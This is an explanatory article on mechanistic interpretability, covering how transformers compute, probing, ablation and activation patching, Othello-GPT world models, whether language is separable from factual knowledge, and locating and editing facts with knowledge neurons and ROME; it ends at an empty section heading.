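# Where Language Models Store Knowledge, and Whether Language Can Be Separated from Task Knowledge

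## How a language model computes, and how researchers look inside it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text, usually in many languages, and the finished model can answer questions, translate, summarise and write code. It can often answer the same question in several languages. For example, when asked for the capital of France, it answers "Paris" in English and "巴黎" (Paris) in Chinese.

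A network could acquire this ability in two ways. It might hold a single body of knowledge about the world, with a small amount of machinery around it that converts English or Chinese into a common form and back. Researchers could then change the machinery without changing the knowledge, which is roughly what the separable world-model hypothesis claims. Or it might hold several bodies of knowledge, each tied to the language of the texts it came from, so that the English fact about Paris and the Chinese one are stored separately even though they agree. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers choose how a model learns but do not directly choose what it learns, so the model's design cannot show which possibility is correct. Finding out requires experiments on trained models, using the tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a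 network's internal computations.

### From a prompt to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. This section explains what a transformer does using the prompt "The capital of France is" and its Chinese counterpart, 法国的首都是 (literally "France's capital is").

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from very small units and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The small Chinese-English model in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) has a vocabulary of 65,029 tokens. Its developers built the Chinese part separately because they thought the usual procedure was a poor fit for Chinese characters.

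The English prompt usually becomes five tokens, one for each word. Chinese is written without spaces, and how it is split depends on the tokenizer. A tokenizer trained on plenty of Chinese might produce four tokens: 法国 (France), 的 (a possessive particle), 首都 (capital) and 是 (is). One trained mainly on English may break the same characters into smaller pieces. *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that the same set of programming problems took 15% more tokens in Chinese than in English with a tokenizer from the GPT family, and about 8% fewer with the tokenizer of the Chinese GLM models. With either kind of tokenizer, the two prompts about France have no tokens in common.

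The model replaces each token with its own row in a table called the embedding matrix. The row is a vector of perhaps 4,096 numbers. "France" and 法国 have separate rows, and nothing in the architecture makes them alike, so any resemblance between them comes from training.

From here on, every token position carries a running vector through the model's stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised the view of this vector as a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer has two parts, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Each part reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. With h for the stream as it enters a layer:

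h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The next layer starts from h″. (The formulas omit a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Each part only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier parts added. Researchers can therefore isolate one part's contribution and remove it.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention module contains several attention heads that work in parallel. At every position, a head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "is", the head takes the dot product of the query at "is" and the key at each position to get a score. It divides the scores by a constant and passes them through softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. If the weights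 are 0.7 for "France", 0.2 for "capital" and 0.1 for the other three tokens together, the head blends the value vectors in those proportions. It then multiplies the blend by a fourth matrix to bring it back to full width and adds the result to the stream at "is".

A mask prevents each position from using information from later ones, so word order affects what each state can reflect. In the English prompt, "France" comes after "capital of", so the state at "France" can already reflect that the text concerns a capital. In the Chinese prompt, 法国 comes first, so the state there cannot. The last token is the only position where the whole question is available in both runs.

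The MLP works on one position at a time:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ compares the stream with a large number of learned patterns and gives each a score. In the original design, the function σ sets negative scores to zero. W₂ then writes a result back to the stream. Each number between the two matrices is a neuron, and a neuron with the value 3 adds three times its own column of W₂ to the stream. Among newer models, mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many MLPs, and Llama 3 multiplies two such sets of scores together. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) therefore counts each number that enters the final matrix as a neuron, which gives 229,376 neurons for Llama-3.2-3B and 458,752 for Mistral-7B. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for directions, which are fixed vectors in the stream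 that may not line up with any single neuron.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A lecture example in the University of Oxford's *Transformers* (2025) uses the scores 1.00, 2.00 and 0.50. Raising e to each score gives 2.72, 7.39 and 1.65, which sum to 11.76. Dividing each result by that sum gives probabilities of 0.23, 0.63 and 0.14. If the whole vocabulary were "Lyon", "Paris" and "London", with those scores in that order, the model would give "Paris" a probability of 63%. To produce a longer answer, the software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again.

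The Chinese prompt has to produce a high score for 巴黎, which has its own entry (or entries) in the vocabulary. So the two runs start at different rows of one table and end at different rows of another, but they pass through the same layers in between.

### Parameters and activations

The matrices above consist of parameters, also called weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the vectors that the model computes anew for each prompt, including the residual stream and the neuron values.

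*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan et al., 2026) explains that in any one run, a model can draw only on its weights and the text of the prompt. The prompt "The capital of France is" does not contain the word "Paris", so the answer must come from the parameters. If a prompt instead states that the capital of Zorvia, an invented country, is Melk and then asks for the capital of Zorvia, the weights contain nothing that links the two names, so the activations have to carry the fact from the statement to the question. Where a model stores a fact is therefore a question about its parameters, while what it represents as it processes a sentence is a question about its activations. An experiment that answers one of these questions does not automatically answer the other.

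### Scoring a model in nats

Researchers usually measure how well a model predicts text by its negative log-likelihood (NLL). This is the average of −ln p over the tokens in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and it is measured in nats. NLL is 0 if the model gave every token a probability of 1, and it rises as the predictions get worse.

Suppose a short Chinese text has three tokens to predict, and the model gives the right ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The scores are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22 nats, with a mean of 0.77. If a researcher switches off some neurons and the probabilities fall to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.4, the scores become 3.00, 3.00 and 0.92, with a mean of 2.30. The damage is about 1.5 nats per token, and the typical probability of the right token (the geometric mean) has fallen from 0.46 to 0.10. A rise of 1 nat divides this probability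 by about 2.7, and a rise of 2.3 nats divides it by about ten.

NLL scores in different languages are not directly comparable. The score is per token, and a token of Chinese may cover more or less text than a token of English, so 2 nats in one language is not equivalent to 2 nats in the other. NLL on running text also reflects everything that goes into prediction, from grammar to facts. If a model's NLL on Chinese rises, it predicts Chinese worse, but it may or may not have lost facts such as the capital of France.

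### What each experiment can show

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on new, usually narrower text, adjusting the parameters to lower the NLL on that text. Full fine-tuning changes all the parameters. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8 (the width of the thin matrices), this means training 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers instead of the 16.8 million in W. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model, and subtracting BA at the end restores it. A researcher can also train only chosen layers. This shows what those weights can learn and, with tests before and after, what else the training disturbed. It does not show where the model held a skill beforehand,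 because training can create a new way of computing an answer and leave the old one in place.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, without changing the model, to predict some property of the input. For instance, it might use the residual stream at layer 15 to predict whether a sentence is English or Chinese. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the information can be decoded from that layer, but not that the model uses it, since later layers may never read it. A flexible probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples, so careful studies train a second probe on random labels and report the difference in accuracy, called selectivity. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 55% on the random ones has a selectivity of 40 points. Low accuracy is weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that the probe cannot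 decode. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, then testing them by intervening on the model. In amnesic probing, for example, the researcher subtracts the probe's direction from the activations and checks whether the output changes.

Ablation switches off part of the model during a run and measures what is lost. A transformer has no null value for a component, so the researcher must write something in its place. Zero ablation writes zeros, which is easy but arbitrary, and some of the damage may come only from giving later layers an input unlike any in training. Mean ablation writes the component's average over a set of reference texts, which keeps the network nearer its normal range. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes the general point that this deletes what varies across those texts and preserves what is constant. The choice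 of texts therefore matters when studying language. An average over Chinese texts keeps the signal that the text is Chinese, while an average over many languages largely removes it. The choice of replacement value can also change the result greatly. In one test in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which kept only the components under study and replaced all the others, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with values taken from a different input.

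Removing thousands of neurons may also hurt a model no matter which neurons are chosen. To correct for this, researchers use a count-matched random control. They ablate the same number of randomly chosen neurons and subtract the resulting damage. If random ablation had raised the NLL in the example above from 0.77 to 0.87, the damage specific to the chosen neurons would be 2.30 − 0.87 = 1.43 nats. Armstrong and colleagues also exclude from both groups the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activity, because removing them harms everything the model does.

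With such controls, ablation can show that a component is necessary for a task, but not that it stores the knowledge, which might only pass through it on the way to the output. If ablating a component has no effect, the component may still matter, because other components sometimes compensate for its removal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite a case in which backup components made up for about 70% of the loss.

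Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt, such as "The capital of Italy is", and saves its activations. In a second run, on "The capital of France is", the researcher replaces one activation, say the residual stream at "France" after layer 10, with the one saved at "Italy", and lets the run continue. If the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", that activation carries the identity of the country and the later layers use it. Repeating this for every layer and position gives a map of where the model carries this information. The best single measure is usually the "Rome" logit minus the "Paris" logit, but this difference can also rise when a patch only lowers the "Paris" logit, so it helps to check each logit separately.

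The choice of prompts determines what the map shows. Patching from 法国的首都是 into its English counterpart, "The capital of France is", changes the language but not the fact. Patching from 意大利的首都是, the Chinese prompt about Italy, into the same English prompt changes both. An output of "Rome" would then suggest that the patched state carried the country in a form the English run could use, while 罗马, the Chinese name for Rome, would suggest that it carried the language too. The last token is the natural place for such a patch, since "France" is the fourth token in the English prompt and the first in the Chinese one.

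Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, so it misses a component that does the same job in both runs. Copying an activation from a working run into a failing one tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying from the failing run into the working one tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. For example, if two components can each do the job alone, restoring either one brings the answer back, but breaking only one changes nothing.

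Suppose a researcher switches off or retrains the neurons that matter most for Chinese, and the model no longer completes 法国的首都是 ("The capital of France is") with 巴黎 ("Paris"). The model may have lost the fact, or it may have kept the fact and lost only the ability to understand the question or write the answer in Chinese.

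## What it would mean for a world model to be separable from language

To tell whether a network has lost a fact or lost a language, researchers need to define what it means for the network to hold knowledge separately from the words for it. They usually discuss this under the name "world model", a term with several meanings. In reinforcement learning, it often means a simulator that predicts the effects of actions. Here it has a weaker meaning, an internal representation of the state of the thing described, which the network uses to produce its output.

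### What counts as a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn this idea into conditions that an experiment can check. They start from a world W, such as a board game in progress. An observation function α turns the world into data X, for instance by writing down the moves. The network then maps X to an output Y, such as a score for each possible next move. Cutting the network at some layer splits it into two functions. The earlier layers, f₁, turn the data into activations Z, and the later layers, f₂, turn Z into the output:

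W —α→ X —f₁→ Z —f₂→ Y

The network contains a world model M at that layer if a simple function g can read M off the activations, and if the result matches a simple description φ₁ of the world:

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w), for every state w of the world

In practice g is usually a linear probe, and the equation need only hold approximately. The functions must be simple because a complicated enough g could work out the board from the moves by itself, which would reveal nothing about the network. Li and colleagues then add conditions to rule out trivial cases:

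- A world model is learned if no equally simple function can read M straight off the input. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of relations such as country and capital. Finding that map inside a language model therefore does not show that the model's own computation produced it.
- It is emergent if no equally simple function can read M off the output. A network whose task is to label reviews as positive or negative will represent sentiment somewhere, because the task demands it.
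- It is causal if some aspect of the output depends on the activations through M. A successful probe does not establish this.

The word "uses" in the working definition above refers to the causal condition. Good performance is not enough, because a lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe without containing a model of the game.

### Othello-GPT

The standard example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that plays the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly give the current colour of any disc.

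According to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), the network has 8 layers and 25.3 million parameters and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only move lists such as E3, D3, C4, with no board and no rules. Kenneth Li, who led the original work, reports in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023) that the trained network made an illegal move 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% before training.

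Li's team trained 64 small probes, one per square, to read whether the square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network of the same design, so most of what they read came from training. The network's output does not determine the board, since different boards can allow the same set of next moves.

To test causation, the team edited the activations so that one disc appeared to have the other colour, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per board, against 2.68 without the edits. The edits worked equally well for boards that no sequence of moves can produce, so it is unlikely that they only steered the network towards a similar game from training. The original probes were nonlinear, but *Actually Othello GPT Has a Linear Emergent World* reports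 that linear probes work if the labels are "my colour" and "the opponent's colour" instead of black and white. The network plays both sides, so it tracks the board from the viewpoint of whoever moves next.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the network's computation as two steps, in which it updates its internal representation of the board and then uses that representation to predict legal moves. A language model with a separable world model would do something similar on a much larger scale.

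In 2025, researchers repeated the experiment with seven language models: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. The models reached up to 99% accuracy when the researchers matched their features to the board without labelled examples. The features were also very similar across models, so the original result is harder to dismiss as a quirk of one small network. However, 99% is a best case, and similar features do not establish that each model uses the board.

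A more serious doubt is whether representing the board helps a network learn anything new about Othello. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained networks on 20 million Othello games and then gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tuned the networks on small samples of these labels and tested their predictions on other games. If a network uses the board, it should predict the same label for two games that reach the same position by different routes. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the trained transformer scored 0.70 on this test and an untrained one scored 0.71. On a second test, of whether the network gave different positions different labels, the trained transformer scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84. Training on Othello had not helped the transformer learn something new about Othello boards. Four other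 architectures did improve on the same-position test after training, but they also got worse at telling positions apart.

When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. It had recovered "enough of" the board for its original task. Li and colleagues accept that Othello-GPT combines its board with brittle heuristics. So a network can meet their definition of a world model, at least approximately, and still fail to use that model for any other task.

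### The hypothesis as four premises

Language adds a second observation function to this scheme. An English author and a Chinese author can describe the same France, so α_en and α_zh turn one world into two kinds of text. In this notation, the core of the separable world-model hypothesis is that a single function g reads the same state from both:

g(f₁(α_en(w))) = g(f₁(α_zh(w))) = φ₁(w)

The full hypothesis has four premises:

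1. The model has one store of knowledge about the world, which serves every language.
2. Language-specific components read from this store and write to it, converting text into its format and back.
3. Researchers can change the language-specific components without altering the store, and the store without altering those components.
4. Whatever the model learns through one language is available through all of them.

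A commenter on an AI alignment forum set out much of this idea in the days of GPT-3, after a demonstration that the model could not handle words spelled backwards. The commenter wanted to distinguish a model that represents a situation abstractly and then translates it into words from a model that only produces words. They argued that if the world model and language model are separate, training in a new language "should, if done well, only change the second".

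The proposed test would measure how much ability a model loses when working in backwards writing, pig Latin or simple ciphers, and how much fine-tuning it needs to recover. These encodings are convenient because they keep English grammar, so a model could handle them by swapping one word for another. French would be harder because word-by-word substitution does not produce good French.

The proposal is sensible, but a large loss of ability would be hard to interpret. A tokenizer breaks reversed words into unfamiliar pieces, so the model might fail because it can't read the question. Fast recovery after a little fine-tuning on a cipher would be more informative, because that training can't reteach the model facts such as the world's capitals.

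Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, ran what amounts to a cipher experiment on Othello, but with both versions present from the start of training instead of one added later. They trained the network on 20 million ordinary games and 20 million games with the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The probe directions for the two versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.03 (1 means identical directions), which is what chance would give. However, a single rotation of the space at each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions after the best rotation.

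The researchers then fed the network an ordinary game and applied one fixed rotation to its activations partway through. The network predicted the right moves in the scrambled vocabulary almost perfectly. It had evidently learned the same structure for both versions. It is less clear, at least to an outsider, whether it had one store, because a network with two separate copies of the board, built the same way, would also have two sets of directions that match after a rotation.

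### Four senses of "separable"

Researchers can mean at least four things when they call language and knowledge separable, and each calls for a different experiment.

- Decodable apart: probes can read the language of a text and its content from different directions in the activations.
- Causally dissociable: an intervention can change the language of the answer and leave its content alone, or the other way round.
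- Disjoint parameters: the weights that handle a language and the weights that hold the facts do not overlap.
- Independently trainable: further training can add or change a language without disturbing the facts, and add or change a fact for all languages at once.

The usual evidence for causal dissociation is a double dissociation, a design neuropsychologists developed to study patients with brain damage. Suppose ablating component A ruins a model's Chinese but spares its arithmetic. This alone proves little, because arithmetic might simply be more robust to most kinds of damage. If ablating component B ruins arithmetic but spares Chinese, a general difference in robustness can't explain both results. For language and facts, a double dissociation would require one kind of damage that leaves the model unable to handle Chinese but still able to name Paris in English, and another that leaves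 it writing fluent Chinese and English but naming the wrong city.

A model could be separable in all the other senses without its parts being independently trainable. For example, a small network could answer questions about capitals using five parts that share no weights. An English reader and a Chinese reader each turn a question into a code for the country, a store turns the country code into a city code, and an English writer and a Chinese writer each turn the city code into a word. The network keeps language and country on different coordinates of the residual stream, so probes can read each separately. Switching off the Chinese reader and writer removes Chinese but leaves every English answer correct, while scrambling the store makes the answers wrong but leaves both languages fluent.

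Suppose Zorvia, the invented country from earlier, moves its capital from Melk to a new town called Dorn. A researcher fine-tunes the network on English sentences that report the move. If the training changes the store's entry for Zorvia, the Chinese answer may change too. But the training could instead change the English writer, so that it turns the old code for Melk into the word "Dorn". The English sentences about the capital would then be correct, the Chinese answer would still be Melk, and the network would also call Melk "Dorn" in English sentences about anything else.

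The researcher could prevent this by freezing the readers and writers, which is possible because the parts share no weights. The store would then need a new code for Dorn. Training on English would favour a code that makes the English writer produce "Dorn", but it would not test what the Chinese writer produces from that code. Separating the parts cleanly before training therefore does not determine which parts the training will change, or whether the model will be able to express what it learns in another language.

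In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) found a similar gap in real networks. They wrote Othello games in several artificial languages, each with its own tokens for the same 64 squares. When two languages shared no tokens, a probe trained on one got only 53% of squares right in the other. Accuracy rose to 97% when the languages shared four "anchor" tokens, which are moves written the same way in both. The shared board representation also causally affected the network's predictions. In a network with aligned languages, editing the board with the other language's probe left 0.20 errors on average, compared with 0.19 using the language's own probe.

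Next, they pretrained networks on a narrow set of games, to leave room for improvement, and fine-tuned them on a broader set in one language. Even with eight anchor tokens and well-aligned boards, performance in the other language declined. Transfer appeared only when they changed the pretraining so that the network took input in two languages but always produced its predictions in a common third vocabulary. That fits the thought experiment, because a network with a single output vocabulary has no separate English writer for training to alter. The artificial languages had fewer than 180 tokens each, so the failure may not carry over to real ones. The failure does show that premise 4 needs to be tested separately, even in a model that seems to satisfy premise 1.

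### Three rival accounts

If the separable world-model hypothesis is wrong, the model must organise its knowledge in some other way. Three alternatives seem most plausible.

The simplest case is compartmentalised knowledge, where what a model learns in one language does not help it answer in another. Knowledge could also be partly compartmentalised. When Hua and colleagues trained a network on 20 artificial languages without anchor tokens, the languages fell into clusters, and the board representation was shared within each cluster but largely not between clusters. A real model might likewise pool what it learns from Spanish and Portuguese but keep what it learns from Chinese separate.

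Knowledge could also be task-bound, meaning that the model can use a fact only in the kind of question through which it learned it. The Othello results of Vafa and colleagues point this way, and their experiment with planets is more striking. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly (an R² above 0.9999), then fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity on each planet. When they fitted a formula to its predictions on each of five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, none of them Newton's law. Similarly, a language model with task-bound knowledge would be able to complete "The capital of France is" but unable to use the same fact in a different kind of question.

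Chawla and colleagues provide evidence against a strong version of this view. They trained networks on pairs of games with different rules, including ordinary Othello and a variant in which only the two outermost trapped discs flip. A probe trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe. The network distinguished between the two games mainly on squares where their rules gave different results, and a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers determined which rules it applied. Before steering, moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 0.48 of the probability assigned to moves legal in just one of the two games. Steering the circuit one way raised this share to 0.68, and steering it the other way cut it to 0.01.

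The two sets of results may not conflict. Chawla and colleagues trained on both games at once, so a shared board was useful throughout training, whereas Vafa and colleagues asked networks to reuse a board for something their training had never rewarded. The capital of France appears in many kinds of sentence in a language model's training data, which is closer to the first situation, but many obscure facts will appear in only one kind.

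The last rival hypothesis is that the model has a dominant internal language. It might convert a Chinese question into something close to English, find the answer there, and translate it back. This would look much like the separable hypothesis, with one store of knowledge and conversion at both ends, but the store would itself be in a language. Damaging the model's English would then also damage its answers in Chinese, contrary to premise 3.

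The table shows what each account, in its pure form, predicts for four experiments on a model that knows English and Chinese. In the dominant-language row, the dominant language is English.

| Account | Ablate Chinese-specific components, ask in English | Ablate English-specific components, ask in Chinese | Teach a fact in English, ask in Chinese | Teach a fact through one kind of question, ask another kind |
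|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable world model | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Compartmentalised knowledge | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| Task-bound knowledge | Correct | Correct | Correct for the same kind of question | Wrong |
| Dominant internal language | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Correct |

All four accounts predict that a model will still answer in English after it loses its Chinese-specific components. This experiment is the easiest to run, but success would fit compartmentalised knowledge, with a separate store of facts for each language, as well as a separable world model. The same is true of a double dissociation between English and Chinese. Experiments that teach the model a fact can distinguish these two accounts, but a failure there is ambiguous because, as in the case of Zorvia, the training may have changed a language-specific component and left a shared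 store unchanged.

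## Where factual knowledge is stored

If researchers knew which parts of a model hold its facts, they could check directly whether training had changed a shared store or only the components around it. Much of the search has focused on the MLPs, which contain about two-thirds of the parameters in the original transformer design.

### MLPs as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each neuron in an MLP works like an entry in a memory. The neuron's row in the first matrix, W₁, is its key, and its column in the second matrix, W₂, is its value. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in an attention head.) If kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of neuron i, and we leave out the constant b₂, the MLP formula becomes a sum over neurons:

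MLP(h) = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ · h + bᵢ) vᵢ

The key determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the value is what the neuron then adds to the stream.

For example, suppose that the stream has only five numbers, which represent "France", "Italy", "capital", "Paris" and "Rome", and that the MLP has two neurons:

| Neuron | Key | Bias | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | −1 | (0, 0, 0, 3, 0) |
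| 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) | −1 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 3) |

At the word "France" in "The capital of France is", the stream is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0). Neuron 1's score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and neuron 2's is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the MLP adds neuron 1's value once. The stream becomes (1, 0, 1, 3, 0), which now contains "Paris". In a sentence about French cheese, the stream would be (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), neither score would exceed zero, and the MLP would add nothing.

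Geva and colleagues looked for such pairs in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 neurons, found the 25 training passages that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16 more of the patterns concerned meaning, such as text about television shows.

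However, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's overall top word was not the top word of any single neuron. Unlike the fact in the example, most facts therefore probably do not have their own neuron.

The example also doesn't specify whether the fourth number represents the English word "Paris" or the city. If it represents the word, a Chinese question needs another neuron that adds 巴黎. One neuron can work for both languages if the number represents the city and later layers choose the word. Geva and colleagues compared the top word of each neuron's value with the word that followed the neuron's most activating text. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, against 0.0004% by chance, so at least some late neurons write particular words. The values in earlier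 layers might use a format that is not tied to words, but we can't tell from a model trained only on English whether several languages would share it.

The key-value view remains influential. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these memories with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into simpler features, and finds that the autoencoders' features are only slightly more interpretable.

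### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried to find the neurons responsible for individual facts. They used BERT, an older kind of transformer that fills in blanks, and gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". Their method had three steps:

1. For each neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps. At each step they measured how much a small further increase would raise the probability of "Dublin". The average of these measurements, multiplied by the normal activation, gave the neuron's score.
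2. They kept the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score for that prompt.
3. They repeated this with several wordings of the same fact and kept only the neurons that most of the wordings shared. This was meant to remove neurons that responded to the grammar of one prompt.

This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts of different types shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons that the team picked only for being highly active had almost no effect.

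A 29% reduction is relative, so an answer with a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43 and might well remain the model's first choice. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) re-examined the idea in BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, and found that changing such neurons usually shifted the probabilities without changing the answer. The same scoring method also picked out neurons for grammatical patterns, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to separate knowledge from language.

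### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, turned from single neurons to whole layers. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
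2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model loses track of what the sentence is about.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer.

If the probability of "Seattle" is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.30 in the restored run, the restored activation has an indirect effect of 0.20, out of a total effect of 0.80.

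Meng and colleagues applied this to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15 of the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the best MLP layer recovered 6.6 points and the best attention layer 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

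In a further test, they severed the later MLPs by holding them at their corrupted values while restoring the stream at the subject. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer helped the model recover the correct answer. Severing attention had no similar effect. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject when they process its last token, and that attention later copies the relevant property to the end of the prompt.

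To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites a fact by changing W₂ in one MLP. It treats W₂ as a memory whose key is the whole pattern of neuron activations, instead of giving each neuron its own key. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME works as follows:

1. It finds the key k*, which is the average pattern of neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle" after various random opening texts.
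2. It finds the value v*, by searching for an MLP output at that token that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes W₂ so that k* now produces v*:

Ŵ₂ = W₂ + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − W₂k*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives W₂k* + (v* − W₂k*), which equals v*, as required. The matrix C records which neurons tend to be active together in Wikipedia text, and it directs the change away from patterns that many other subjects share.

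In the two-neuron example above, France activates the neurons in the pattern (1, 0) and Italy in the pattern (0, 1). To change the model's stored capital of France to Rome, ROME would add (0, 0, 0, −3, 3) to neuron 1's value, which would not affect sentences about Italy. If Italy's pattern were (0.2, 1), a simple version of the edit would leak a fifth of the change into those sentences. The C term reduces this leakage.

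Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of invented facts. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases after rounding, and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that should not have changed, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced that figure to 40.4%. When they edited the model to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, it also wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, which suggests the edit changed more than one sentence.

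However, the edits worked in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" did not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". The 2024 critique of knowledge neurons found that ROME edits also failed to carry over to synonyms and symmetric relations. The edits seem to change what the model recalls when given a particular name, rather than a fact it can recall from either direction. Later methods such as MEMIT extended ROME to many facts at once but kept its assumption that tracing shows where to edit.

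### Does tracing show where to edit?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at various layers, edited the fact with ROME at the same layers, and recorded how well each edit worked. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where the effect is largest.

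Tracing effects did not predict editing success. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts traced to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing still worked well in layers 4 to 9.

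Meng and colleagues can be partly defended, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer that Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. They then designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, with a noisy subject and the correct answer as the target. Tracing helped predict success on this task, but choosing an early-to-middle layer without using the tracing result still worked better.

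This is likely because every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at layer 6 can write a strong signal for "Paris" that outweighs whatever layer 17 adds for "Seattle". The edit would then change the answer without changing the original stored fact.

### What "stored at" can mean

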